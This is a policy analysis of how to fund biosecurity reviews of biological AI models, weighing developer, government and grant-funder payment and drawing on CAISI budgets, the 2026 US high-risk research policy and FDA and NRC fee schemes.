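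Where a developer has a corporate partner, that partner is the most convincing choice to pay for the review. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, the 2,000 processors that NVIDIA provided for Evo 2 cost $96,000 a day, which is more than triage and a computer-based review together. A $1.1 million review would cost about as much as eleven days of that computing. A partner that gives this much could reasonably pay for a review too, and a rule could require it to. The partner may want the model released, so the ban on financial ties between developer and evaluator should also cover the partner.

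Most university laboratories don't have a partner like that. Charging the developer would suit companies and a few large collaborations, but a small laboratory with a flagged model would usually need outside funding for the review.

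## The case for government funding

If a small laboratory can't pay for the review of a flagged model, the government is the obvious alternative, because the public gets most of the benefit from a good review. Safety from epidemics is a public good, meaning that one person's protection doesn't reduce anyone else's and nobody can exclude the people who didn't pay. A university that spends $77,000 to learn that its protein model could help someone enhance a virus gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Without a rule or a subsidy, it will probably buy too little review.

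Safety review is a public good, but that alone doesn't mean taxpayers should pay for it. Clean air is a public good too, and governments mostly get it by making factories pay. Unlike a factory, though, a laboratory that gives its model away has no customers to pass the cost on to. Governments fund basic research because most of its benefits go to people other than the researchers, and it seems fair to treat safety review as part of the cost of that research.

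The case for government funding is strongest for the fixed cost of building tests. If developers paid for review, the first laboratory to need a new test might have to cover the whole cost of building it, and later ones would get it cheaply, so few laboratories would volunteer to go first.

Governments also have information that evaluators lack. Intelligence agencies may know which groups have tried to obtain a pathogen and what stopped them. A reviewer needs to know this to judge whether a model removes a real obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel made up largely of former senior US officials, argues that AI developers can't build meaningful safeguards without threat information from the government, and compares sharing it to the way officials warn companies about hackers. This is an argument for government involvement, not necessarily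 government funding, since officials could in principle brief an evaluator that a university had hired. But an intelligence agency would probably be much more willing to brief the government's own staff or contractors.

### Officials or hired evaluators

Officials can see classified information more easily than accredited evaluators can, and their expertise doesn't leave the government when a contract ends. But hiring them is difficult. Under the earlier assumptions, triage and computer-based reviews would need about 26 full-time staff worldwide. A single country would need fewer, but they would have to understand several very different kinds of model.

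Hiring limits could make this harder. A House bill that would write CAISI into law caps the number of "critical technical experts" it can hire. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment in June to remove the cap, then withdrew it, saying the right number wasn't yet clear.

A government that buys reviews avoids the hiring problem but still faces the shortage of evaluators. The British government received only one bid for its contract with SaferAI. If only one firm can test a given kind of model, a government may not get a better price than a university would. But it can offer several years of work and insist on owning the tests it pays for, so that another evaluator can use them later.

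A mixture looks most practical, with officials doing the triage and assigning the flagged models to evaluators on fixed terms. Triage needs consistency and access to threat information more than specialised skill. Because the laboratory would have no part in choosing the evaluator, the evaluator would have little reason to please it.

### What advocates ask for

Advocates of a larger government role mostly ask for staff, tests and facilities, and say little about who should pay for each review. Pannu comes close to asking for government-funded review of academic models. In the December 2025 testimony, Pannu urged Congress to give CAISI the authority to define which biological models pose risks to society, and the authority and resources to create ways of evaluating them before development and before release. CAISI already worked with AI companies to test chatbots for biological risks, but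 Pannu said biological models had not received the same treatment.

Pannu wants the review results to have consequences. For example, the rules might forbid developers to publish the code or weights of a model that could reliably design many kinds of working viruses. Only a narrow set of advanced models would face such oversight, which would also limit the cost to the government.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense calls for investment in secure facilities to test specialised biological models, as well as frontier chatbots and open-weight models, before deployment. It says that the United States has "woefully underinvested" in the ability to evaluate biological risk, and it wants the datasets, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis. But it gives no dollar figure, and it expects industry and other countries to contribute too.

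*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, a plan for frontier AI models from the nonprofit evaluator SecureBio, proposes compulsory independent evaluation of any model the government buys or deploys. It also proposes protecting developers from lawsuits if they submit to testing and fix any problems found. The plan cites the release of Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as an example of what happens without a settled process. Officials worried that users could get around the model's safeguards, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted the restrictions.

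That episode is a fair argument for having evaluators ready in advance, though SecureBio does evaluations under contract and would presumably gain from more demand. The plan names no public payer. It would do little for academic biology, because a laboratory that publishes its model weights usually sells nothing to the government. A federal laboratory that ran Evo 2 might count as "deploying" it, but the weights would already be public by then.

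The broadest of these proposals is a report from Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026. Sherwood Randall, in *Deterrence by Resilience*, recommends compulsory biosecurity evaluations before deployment for AI models above certain thresholds of computing power and biological capability. CAISI or another federal body would set the testing standards. Developers that arranged independent audits and adopted other safeguards would get four kinds of incentive in return, which differ a lot in their value to a nonprofit:

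- **Priority access to federal test facilities** would help most. A laboratory could use the government's computers, tests and perhaps its staff, which would replace some of what it would otherwise have to buy.
- **Protection from lawsuits** might reassure a university's lawyers, but it wouldn't pay an evaluator.
- **Preference in government purchasing** is worth little to a laboratory that gives its model away.
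- **Tax credits** are worth little to most universities and nonprofits, because they generally owe no income tax. Congress could make the credits payable in cash, as it did in 2022 for some clean-energy credits, but they would then be close to a grant.

### CAISI's budget

Most of these proposals rely on CAISI, an agency that is small even for its current job. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call. That is less than the $12.6 million a year estimated earlier for reviewing academic and other biological models worldwide. Reviews without laboratory tests, estimated at $4.6 million, would still use almost half of the $10 million.

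The administration has requested $28 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, up from $11 million (slightly more than Roll Call's figure for 2026), according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Gates and Szakal work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. The extra money would support tests for chemical and biological threats, among other things, but the request describes tests of commercial AI systems and doesn't mention academic models. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14% overall.

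Figures from Congress vary more, partly because they measure different things. An authorisation permits spending up to a limit, but only an appropriation provides the money.

| Source | Amount a year | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million | Enacted |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Awaiting Congress |
| House bill on CAISI, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Authorisation only, passed by committee in June |
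| Obernolte's amendment to that bill | $100 million | Withdrawn |

Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" but said that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure. So $20 million may not be the final amount, though it is twice what Congress provided for 2026.

CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has problems besides money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November 2026, reported that the agency had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. Even with a larger budget, an agency in that state might struggle to take on dozens of unfamiliar biological models.

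### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The United States has a new federal review scheme for risky biology, but it covers laboratory experiments. The scheme comes from the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which OSTP, the White House's science policy office, approved on 20 July. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or evade immunity, and could seriously harm society. Research that only might have such a result can still receive federal funding after review by a single government-wide Independent Third-Party Review Body.

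The researcher must first state in writing whether a project might qualify. If it might, the researcher and a university committee, called an institutional review entity, prepare an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. If a federal agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee then write a full assessment and a plan to prevent dangerous results. The review body aims to make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, and the agency makes the final decision. An expedited review, for emergencies and matters of national security, should take no more than 30 days. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not risky.

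This arrangement leaves universities with a lot of the cost. Each committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the projects they review. The university must also appoint a contact official, train its researchers every year and check approved projects at least once a year. If five members each spent 20 hours on one full assessment, their time would cost $10,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, not counting the researcher's own time.

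The policy is unclear about which universities need a committee. According to CITI Program, a provider of compliance training, one part requires a committee only where research might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function work, while another requires one at every institution with federal life sciences funding. The second reading would include many small colleges that may never have a case to review.

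The policy provides no money for the committees and doesn't say who pays for the review body. Presumably the funding agencies will cover it from their existing budgets. OSTP has little to spare. Its budget was $8 million in both 2025 and 2026, and no increase was requested for 2027, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). Agencies were supposed to establish the review body by 18 October 2026. As of early December, there seems to be no public evidence that it is operating.

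Even a fully working body would miss most biological AI models. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including building a model or using one to design a new biological agent, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government lists as a concern. The policy applies once researchers plan to make the designed agent. It would therefore exclude designing Evo 2's bacteriophages on a computer but could in principle cover making them in a laboratory, though harmless phages would hardly meet the test of serious harm to society.

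A scientist seeking a federal grant to train a protein model would still have to sign the statement about risk, because the policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research. But the statement covers what the project would do with a biological agent, not what the finished model would let other people do. A laboratory could honestly answer "no" and then publish a model that made dangerous designs easier.

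OSTP will also convene a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes it as an oversight body that will review how scientists use AI, but the group's only task under the policy is to "monitor advancements". Officials could later extend the review body's work to models, for which they would need to add machine-learning experts. The policy doesn't list machine learning as required expertise, but it allows the body to add other relevant fields.

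### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain has announced much more money for AI and biosecurity, but not for this purpose. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published on 24 October, describes a new independent nonprofit with up to £300 million in support. Only £100 million of that comes from the government. OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. All the companies' support is in kind, so it wouldn't pay for outside reviews.

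The lab will first work on detecting biological threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. Its broader mission includes helping Britain "understand" and "prevent" threats, which could perhaps extend to testing models. However, the announcement does not mention reviewing models from universities, and the lab's ties are to companies that build their own models. One of its partners, the British firm Basecamp Research, will give it access to biological AI models for research.

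The government's share does show that ministers can find money on this scale when they think the purpose is important enough. At the exchange rate used earlier, £100 million is about $130 million, which would cover the estimated worldwide cost of reviews, including retests and developers' time, for about eight years.

### Unstable budgets

A public scheme depends on a legislature passing its budget on time. The US fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release five of its spending bills until 12 November. Agencies have been running on a temporary law that expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws generally keep spending near the previous year's level and don't allow new programmes, so a review scheme due to start in October would probably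 still be waiting to start.

Small schemes would also run short of money in some years even if their budgets arrived on time. Suppose a country expects an average of three laboratory reviews a year, at $1 million each. If the models that need review arrive at random, there will be more than three in about one year in three, and a fixed budget of $3 million will not cover them. A budget of $5 million would be enough in roughly eleven years out of twelve.

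A fund that can keep unspent money for later years would prevent a late budget from immediately stopping reviews, though Congress would still have to put money into it. The Belfer Center report proposes a multiyear trust fund for disease monitoring, with extra money released automatically in an emergency, and the government could set up a smaller one for reviews.

### Queues

Researchers may worry more about delay than about budgets. In 2025 the government suspended about 40 projects that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research, around half of them on tuberculosis. They were still on hold in September 2026, according to the Chinese news article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026). NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the pause would last until the agency, the main US funder of medical research, had set its own requirements.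 The suspension came before the new review system existed, so these projects weren't waiting in an ordinary queue, but they show how long research can wait when officials stop it before designing the review.

The 90-day target would only partly solve the problem for models. It applies "to the extent practicable", carries no penalty if the body misses it, and excludes the time the university spends preparing. A firmer rule could let a model go ahead if officials raised no concern at triage within, say, two weeks. About 95% of models would need no further review, so most laboratories would avoid a long wait. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model that triage had already flagged. If officials ran late on a flagged model, the rule could instead require the government to pay an accredited evaluator to finish the review.

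### Political influence

Critics have a serious reason to worry about political influence at CAISI. Two former government officials, quoted anonymously in the ABC News story, said officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The story doesn't identify any finding that the White House changed, but outsiders will find it harder to check for such changes now that the centre has stopped publishing.

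Politics could also make reviews too strict. The July policy covers all pathogens and is broadly worded. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told Huxiu's source that because of this wording, the policy could be either too lax or too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. A review body for AI models could face the same criticism if its criteria were similarly vague.

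A right of appeal, which the July policy doesn't provide, would help a laboratory that thought its model had been unfairly restricted. But it wouldn't correct a finding that was too lenient, since the developer wouldn't object. Requiring publication of at least a summary of each review and giving reviewers fixed terms would work better for that. The July policy goes part of the way, with an annual public report and a published list of members. Congress could also create a more independent institution by law. GAO, its audit office, notes that two bills introduced in March 2025 would have set up an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. Buying reviews from outside evaluators might also help, although officials who are both funder and judge could still choose the evaluators they liked.

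### Subsidies to companies

If reviews were free for everyone, taxpayers would also pay for reviews of models built by well-funded companies like Isomorphic Labs. That is hard to justify, especially when the company keeps the model private. A free review would benefit the company less if the government made it compulsory, since the company might not have wanted it. But a favourable review could still help the company win customers and investors.

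The simple solution is to charge companies for reviews and keep them free for universities and nonprofits. The rules would need to define when a nonprofit's corporate partner must pay. Companies would still benefit from free reviews of academic models they later used, but so would other users.

Free review would weaken but not remove a laboratory's incentive to avoid unnecessary risks. A flagged laboratory would still lose at least two weeks of a researcher's time, which might be enough for it to leave out data it didn't need.

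## The case for making research funders require and pay for review

A research funder usually reads about a model a year or more before it exists, when the laboratory can still easily change its training data or release plan. A government reviewer who first sees the finished model is too late for such easy changes. Universities already accept grant conditions on ethics review, data sharing and, under a 2026 requirement, purchases of synthetic DNA. A funder could add a condition on biosecurity review without waiting for a new law.

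The best reason for the funder to pay for review as well as require it is that the funder has to weigh both the model's value and its risk, whereas a bill to the laboratory reflects only the risk. The funder supported the model because it expected the science to be worth the money. If it also pays for review, it has to compare that benefit with the full cost of a safe release. It might decide that a vaccine model trained on human viruses is worth the extra $75,000 but a slightly better version of an existing tool isn't.

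A large funder could afford to pay for review. Under the earlier assumptions, one that backed 100 models a year at $500,000 each would spend $200,000 on triage and $375,000 on five computer-based reviews, or a little over 1% of its $50 million. One laboratory review would add $1 million and raise the share to about 3%.

Some scientists also want earlier checks. In *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), a National Academies workshop report, Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said the publication stage was "way too late" to try to stop risky work. Imperiale has helped a scientific society screen papers for dangerous content.

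### Public agencies

Public agencies have by far the most leverage. The federal government paid for more than half of the research and development that US universities carried out in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research*. A condition set by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) would probably reach more academic models than one set by every philanthropy.

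So far, advocates have mostly asked agencies to pay for controlling access to models rather than for reviewing them. In its slides for the same workshop (National Academies, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, 2025), NTI urged government funders such as NSF and NIH to support platforms that control who can use a biological model. On these platforms, the developer keeps the weights private and approved users run the model through an online interface. In January 2026 NTI similarly recommended that funders in general offer free or cheap computing to developers who control access properly, pay for new platforms where none exist, and support shared tools such as standard licences and rubrics for rating risk.

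This would let more developers act on a bad review, but a funder could follow all of NTI's advice without ever hiring an evaluator. It could also be expensive. The people NTI interviewed expected platforms to cost a lot to build and maintain, and academic developers generally don't have the money or staff to manage access themselves.

Agencies might also have to change their existing rules. NTI notes that many funders and most scientific journals require researchers to share data and tools openly. An agency that kept such a rule could pay for a review and then require the laboratory to publish a model that the reviewer wanted restricted.

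At the workshop, Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that government funders had the motivation or expertise to set rules on their own for releasing models. An agency can hire experts, but motivation is harder to supply because the money for reviews would come out of the agency's own research programme, and when a review prevents an accident, the agency may have no visible result to show for it.

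### Philanthropies

Philanthropies can act without Congress, and a few have publicly committed to the Bio Funders Compact, which NTI and the vaccine funder CEPI launched in June 2024. Signatories promise to review proposals for biosecurity and biosafety risks before funding them, and to check later whether researchers follow good practice. They also agree to write a plan for this, put someone in charge of it and share what they learn with other funders.

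NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) covers computational research that could become harmful once someone turns a digital design into physical material. It suggests grant clauses that would let a funder suspend or end its support after a major violation, but it asks signatories only to "consider allocating a fraction of grants funds" to good practice. It also doesn't require third-party review, so a funder's own staff can do the assessment.

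The Compact began with three signatories: CEPI, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund. NTI's project page, *International Bio Funders Compact*, still lists only those three. They all work on health security, so they were probably the easiest funders to persuade. The list does not include the Gates Foundation or Open Philanthropy, which both helped pay for RFdiffusion.

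A foundation that signed now would also have little guidance on AI. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026) gives funders a quick screen for shortlisted proposals and a detailed assessment for the risky ones. But it excludes AI-enabled design that could lead to physical products such as engineered organisms, and NTI is preparing separate guidance for that work. For work done entirely on computers, it tells funders to use any guidelines they already have.

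CEPI has gone furthest. It reserves the right to require a third-party evaluation, asks applicants whether their proposal includes a budget for safety evaluation, and says it may fund activities needed to reduce a project's risks. That funding could cover an evaluator's fee, though CEPI doesn't promise to pay it. CEPI's *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight* says its wider biosecurity policy will apply to new grantees first.

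There seems to be no public record of a grant that has paid an outside body to review a university's biological model. The nearest example is CEPI's review of its own planned AI platform for vaccine development. According to Carter and Olsen in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, CEPI has brought in RAND to identify ways people could misuse the platform and help decide which precautions matter most. Sentinel Bio is a partner in the wider biosecurity work. This shows at least one funder is willing to seek outside advice on a biological AI system, but development of the platform has barely begun, so RAND isn't testing a finished model.

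The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, also used outside experts to develop a framework for managing their risks. Its representative at the workshop, Girish Patangay, thought funders were less able to analyse a model's risks than the researchers building it. That is a good reason for a foundation to hire an evaluator rather than leave the job to the researchers, who may know the model well but know little about how someone could misuse it.

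### How a university would charge for a review

A direct cost belongs to one project, like a researcher's salary. An indirect cost, or overhead, supports many projects at once, like building maintenance or payroll. Each university negotiates an overhead rate with the federal government and adds that percentage to most direct costs of its federal grants. Rates average 58%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Indirect Costs Policy for Research Grants* (2026). Some spending, such as equipment, is exempt, so the overhead universities receive averages 42% of direct costs.

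An outside evaluator's fee for testing one model is a direct cost, so it takes money from the research unless the award grows. The cost of a university committee that did triage for every laboratory would normally count as overhead and be spread over all the university's federal grants, including many that have nothing to do with AI.

In practice, the university might recover none of the committee's cost. Since 1991 the government has capped the administrative part of overhead at 26% of the direct costs that qualify for overhead, according to COGR, an association of research universities. A university with $200 million a year in qualifying direct costs can therefore recover at most $52 million for administration. If it already spends $55 million, it will recover nothing more for a new $300,000 office that reviews models. It would do better to send its models to an outside evaluator and charge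 the grant, even if its own staff could do the work more cheaply.

### The dispute over overhead rates

Universities have also spent almost two years defending the overhead they already get. In February 2025 NIH announced a 15% cap on overhead, and the Department of Energy, NSF and the Department of Defense followed with similar caps. On a grant with $500,000 in direct costs that all qualify for overhead, a cut from 58% to 15% would reduce the university's overhead from $290,000 to $75,000, just enough to pay for one computer-based review.

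The courts have blocked these caps. A federal court permanently barred the NIH version in April 2025, and an appeals court agreed in January 2026. In August a judge ordered the government to pay more than $450,000 in legal fees to a university association that had defeated the Pentagon's cap (Thomas and Scarcella, 2026, *US must pay university group's legal fees in case over Pentagon research*). Since 2018, Congress has also barred NIH's parent department, through annual spending laws, from changing how it sets rates. The administration wants to drop that ban in fiscal 2027 and bring back the 15% cap.

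In the meantime, the White House budget office, OMB, proposed a less direct approach in May 2026. Its rule would leave negotiated rates alone but tell agencies to prefer universities with lower rates when applications are otherwise equal, according to Zhang (2026), in *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs*. Political appointees would make those decisions. If a university still below the 26% cap hired biosecurity staff, its rate would rise, and it could lose a close competition as a result.

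Congress has barred OMB from finalising the rule until 11 December 2026. AIBS, a biologists' association that opposes the rule, says in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that NSF has dropped provisions that relied on the rule, but other agencies are still writing parts of it into their own policies. Knott (2026) writes in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* that a coalition including the Association of American Universities took its concerns to Congress in November.

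As of early December 2026, universities still receive their negotiated rates but can't count on keeping them, so this would be a bad time to ask them to pay for reviews out of overhead. University associations have proposed an alternative that would base overhead on what each grant actually costs to support. That might let a university charge triage to the grant that needed it, but OMB has said the plan could increase payments to large institutions.

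### The precedent of ethics boards

NIH already requires one kind of review as a condition of its grants, and it had to decide who would pay for it. Research on people needs approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States. A study at 15 hospitals could once need 15 separate approvals. In 2016 NIH announced that most such studies would have to use a single board.

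Researchers who supported using a single review board complained about the delays and extra costs of repeated reviews, according to the Federal Register (2016). Some universities and their associations objected to making a single board a condition of funding and asked NIH to offer incentives instead. COGR, one of the associations, warned in its presentation on the draft, *NIH Policy Mandate for a Single IRB of Record*, that the reviewing institution could face new costs.

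NIH's *Scenarios to Illustrate the Use of Direct and Indirect Costs* (2016) explained how to charge for ethical review. If a university taking part in the study used its own board, the main review generally counted as overhead, while extra work for the other sites could be a direct cost. If it hired an independent board, the whole fee was a direct cost. If it arranged to use one of NIH's own boards, no grant money could go to the board.

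For many laboratories, this moved a cost from the university's budget to their own. The University of Washington won't pay an independent board's fees, according to its *Cost of Single IRB Review*. The lead site has to include them in its grant budget, which the university calls "a new responsibility". The lead site also needs extra staff time to coordinate the other sites. Stanford considered using a commercial board partly to avoid hiring more staff, according to COGR. NIH let researchers ask for the money, but asking didn't guarantee a bigger award.

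Some evidence on whether central review saves time and money comes from an older board that the National Cancer Institute set up for its large trials. In 2010 Todd Wagner and colleagues reported that sites using the board finished their reviews about 34 days faster and saved roughly $700 on each initial review, but the board still cost about $55,000 a month more to run than it saved. Biosecurity review would be even less likely to pay for itself, because it would add a review where most laboratories now have none.

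An evaluator of biological models most resembles an independent ethics board, so its fee would probably be a direct cost. If funders followed NIH's example and did nothing more, the laboratory would pay the fee out of its research money.

### A $500,000 award

Suppose a laboratory has a grant with $500,000 in direct costs, and triage flags its model for a $75,000 review. If the award is fixed, paying for the review leaves $425,000 for research, or 15% less. If the $500,000 also has to cover overhead at the average rate of 42%, only about $352,000 would be available for direct costs, and the review would take 21% of that.

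A supplement would protect the research, but $75,000 might not be enough. Universities normally charge overhead on services they buy, so at a 58% rate, a $75,000 fee would add $43,500 in overhead. If the university could treat the evaluator as a research partner and pay it through a subaward, NIH would apply overhead only to the first $25,000, according to the University of Central Florida (UCF, 2026). The table assumes the 58% rate applies to all other direct costs.

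| Arrangement | Left for research | Total cost to the funder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | $500,000 | $790,000 |
| Review paid from the fixed award | $425,000 | $790,000 |
| Supplement, evaluator hired as a contractor | $500,000 | $908,500 |
| Supplement, evaluator paid through an NIH subaward | $500,000 | $879,500 |
| Funder pays the evaluator itself | $500,000 | $865,000 |

Managing one contract costs a university far less than $43,500. The funder would spend less by paying the evaluator directly, and could then choose the evaluator too. If the funder is a public agency, this is government-funded review, except that the money comes from the research budget.

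### Gaps in a grant condition

Grant conditions don't apply to models built without grants. Evo 2 depended heavily on computing donated by NVIDIA, and a university could train a smaller model with its own money or an unrestricted gift.

Many other models, like RFdiffusion, have several funders, each of which might hope that another will pay for the review. NIH's guidance on ethics boards suggests one solution. When 15 institutions have separate grants for the same study, each can budget for its share of an independent board's fee. Divided equally, a $75,000 review would cost each $5,000. But this works because NIH funds all 15 and can give them the same instructions, whereas a foundation, a defence agency and a drug company would have to negotiate. Making the largest funder responsible would be simpler, though a little unfair.

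A laboratory may finish its model after the grant ends, when it can no longer spend the grant money and the funder has no payments left to withhold. To deal with this, the funder could keep the review money in a central reserve and withhold a final payment until the laboratory submits the model. OMB's proposed rule would also let agencies terminate active grants when their priorities change, which could leave a nearly finished model with no money for its review.

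The condition also does not bind people who later modify a published model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a study in which researchers retrained Evo 2 on 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. The retrained model had a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Evo 2's original funders had no contract with those researchers, but the researchers' own funder, if they had one, could have required a review.

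A funder could also require review without paying for it, as the July 2026 policy on high-risk research largely does for university committees. Developers would then have to pay, and poorer institutions would suffer most. NTI advises funders to check whether an institution has its own money and staff for biosecurity or has asked for them in its proposal. If neither is true, the funder can offer help or consider the cheaper option of turning the proposal down.

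Small foundations would struggle to pay for review even if they wanted to. One that supports ten models a year at $500,000 each has about a 40% chance of needing at least one computer-based review and a 10% chance of needing a laboratory review, which alone would cost a fifth of its annual budget. Foundations could share this risk by paying into a joint fund. At the earlier average of $15,750 a model, this foundation would contribute $157,500 a year, whether or not its own grantees needed review. The fund would need far more than three members, though, since a single expensive review could use up several years of one foundation's contributions.

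## The case for a fee schedule with exemptions for nonprofits

A user fee would spread the cost of reviews across developers, much as a joint fund would spread it across foundations. A public authority would estimate the yearly cost of its reviews, set fees to cover it, and pay for all the reviews from the pooled money. The authority would publish the fees in advance, so developers would not negotiate them, and it would assign the reviewers.

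Unlike a user fee, an access charge falls on the people or companies that use a model, for instance through a commercial licence. A levy falls on every firm in an industry, including firms that never submit a model for review.

If reviewing 800 models cost an authority the $12.6 million a year estimated earlier, a flat fee would be $15,750 per model. The developer of an obviously harmless model would overpay, since its triage costs only $2,000, but no developer would face a $1.1 million bill because its model needed laboratory tests. The fee also stays the same whatever triage finds, so applicants have no financial reason to understate their models' risks. Unfortunately, a flat fee also removes the financial incentive to avoid those risks, which was a large part of the appeal of charging each developer for its own review.

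Supporters can also argue that a fee schedule would provide steady income and could charge large companies more so that universities pay less. No authority seems to run such a scheme for biological AI models, so the evidence has to come from fee schemes for medicines and nuclear power.

### FDA fees for drugs and devices

Congress created the FDA's drug fees in 1992 and has to renew them every five years. The current law expires in September 2027. Each year the FDA adjusts a revenue target for inflation, workload and the size of its cash reserve, then sets fees to raise that amount. The drug target for fiscal 2027 is about $1.52 billion before adjustments, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Application fees supply a fifth of the money and annual fees on approved drugs supply the rest, under the method in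 the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026*. This keeps income fairly steady, because the number of drugs on sale changes less from year to year than the number of new applications.

The table combines current rates from FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* and FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

| Charge in fiscal 2027 | Standard | Small business |
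| --- | --- | --- |
| New drug, with clinical data | $4,600,753 | Possible waiver for a first application |
| Approved drug, per year | $416,857 | No set discount |
| High-risk device | $636,732 | $159,183 |
| New kind of lower-risk device | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Device similar to one already on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| Device site registration, per year | $13,785 | Possible waiver for hardship |

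Nonprofit status alone doesn't exempt a drug applicant from the application fee. Drugs for rare diseases are generally exempt, and so are drugs that a state or federal body submits but doesn't distribute commercially. For any other drug, a university would have to ask for a waiver and argue that the fee was a significant barrier to innovation or that waiving it was necessary to protect public health. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model would probably find an automatic exemption much more useful than a waiver it had to argue for.

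The device fee discounts for small businesses are generous. Small businesses make up 51% of the companies that submit devices similar to existing ones and 81% of those that submit new kinds of device, according to FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. If each company in the second group submitted one device, the average fee would be about $75,000, compared with the $191,020 a large company paid.

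The FDA can afford this because many others pay every year. About 30,000 device sites were registered in fiscal 2025, and at the new rate that many would bring in $414 million, almost all of the $418 million base target. Biological AI has no similar group of fee payers, since a laboratory that publishes its model's weights has no factory to register and no product on sale.

In exchange for the fees, the FDA agrees to deadlines. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months of formally accepting them, and on 90% of priority applications within six months. For devices, it reports that it met or was on track to meet 46 of its 48 goals for fiscal 2023 to 2025.

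### Whether the fees made reviews faster

Drug reviews got faster after 1992. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the number of FDA staff explained the improvement, and that it made no clear difference whether fees or appropriations paid their salaries. So the fees probably helped because they reliably paid for more reviewers. A legislature that reliably paid for reviewers itself might get the same result.

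The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems, including withdrawals, than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, it is a reason to set firm deadlines for triage but looser ones for flagged models.

Critics also argue that the FDA depends too much on the companies it regulates, since fees pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs. A company owes the fee whether or not its drug is approved, so a single rejection loses the agency little money. Companies could more plausibly gain influence when the fee program is renewed every five years. For the next round of device fees, the FDA describes "negotiations" with industry and "parallel consultations" with patients, doctors and scientists. For biological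 models, the legislature could avoid this by setting review deadlines without first negotiating them with the companies that pay.

Fee income isn't entirely steady, either. The FDA's annual drug fees are due only after Congress passes a law letting the agency collect and spend them. Fees can also change sharply in small programmes. RAPS reports that the annual fee for factories making certain over-the-counter drugs will rise almost 150% in fiscal 2027, from $19,188 to $47,891, although the programme's base target rose by only 11.5%. That target is about $41 million, more than three times the budget assumed here for biological models.

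### The nuclear fee exemption

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and radioactive materials, set a closer precedent for exempting universities. Congress told it in 1990 to recover about 100% of its budget through fees. When the NRC set fees for fiscal 1991, it exempted nonprofit educational institutions from annual fees, partly on the ground that they couldn't pass the cost on to customers.

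Two companies, Allied-Signal and Combustion Engineering, challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fees in court. In the *Allied-Signal v. NRC* opinion, Judge Williams noted that Congress had also told the agency to divide its costs "fairly and equitably". On 16 March 1993 the court sent the exemption back to the agency to reconsider. A business that couldn't raise its prices could make the same argument as a university. The agency conceded in a paper from that year's rulemaking that it had no data to show that universities couldn't pass the fees on. It also didn't want to judge each licensee's finances, because it would have to hire specialists and raise everyone's fees to pay for them.

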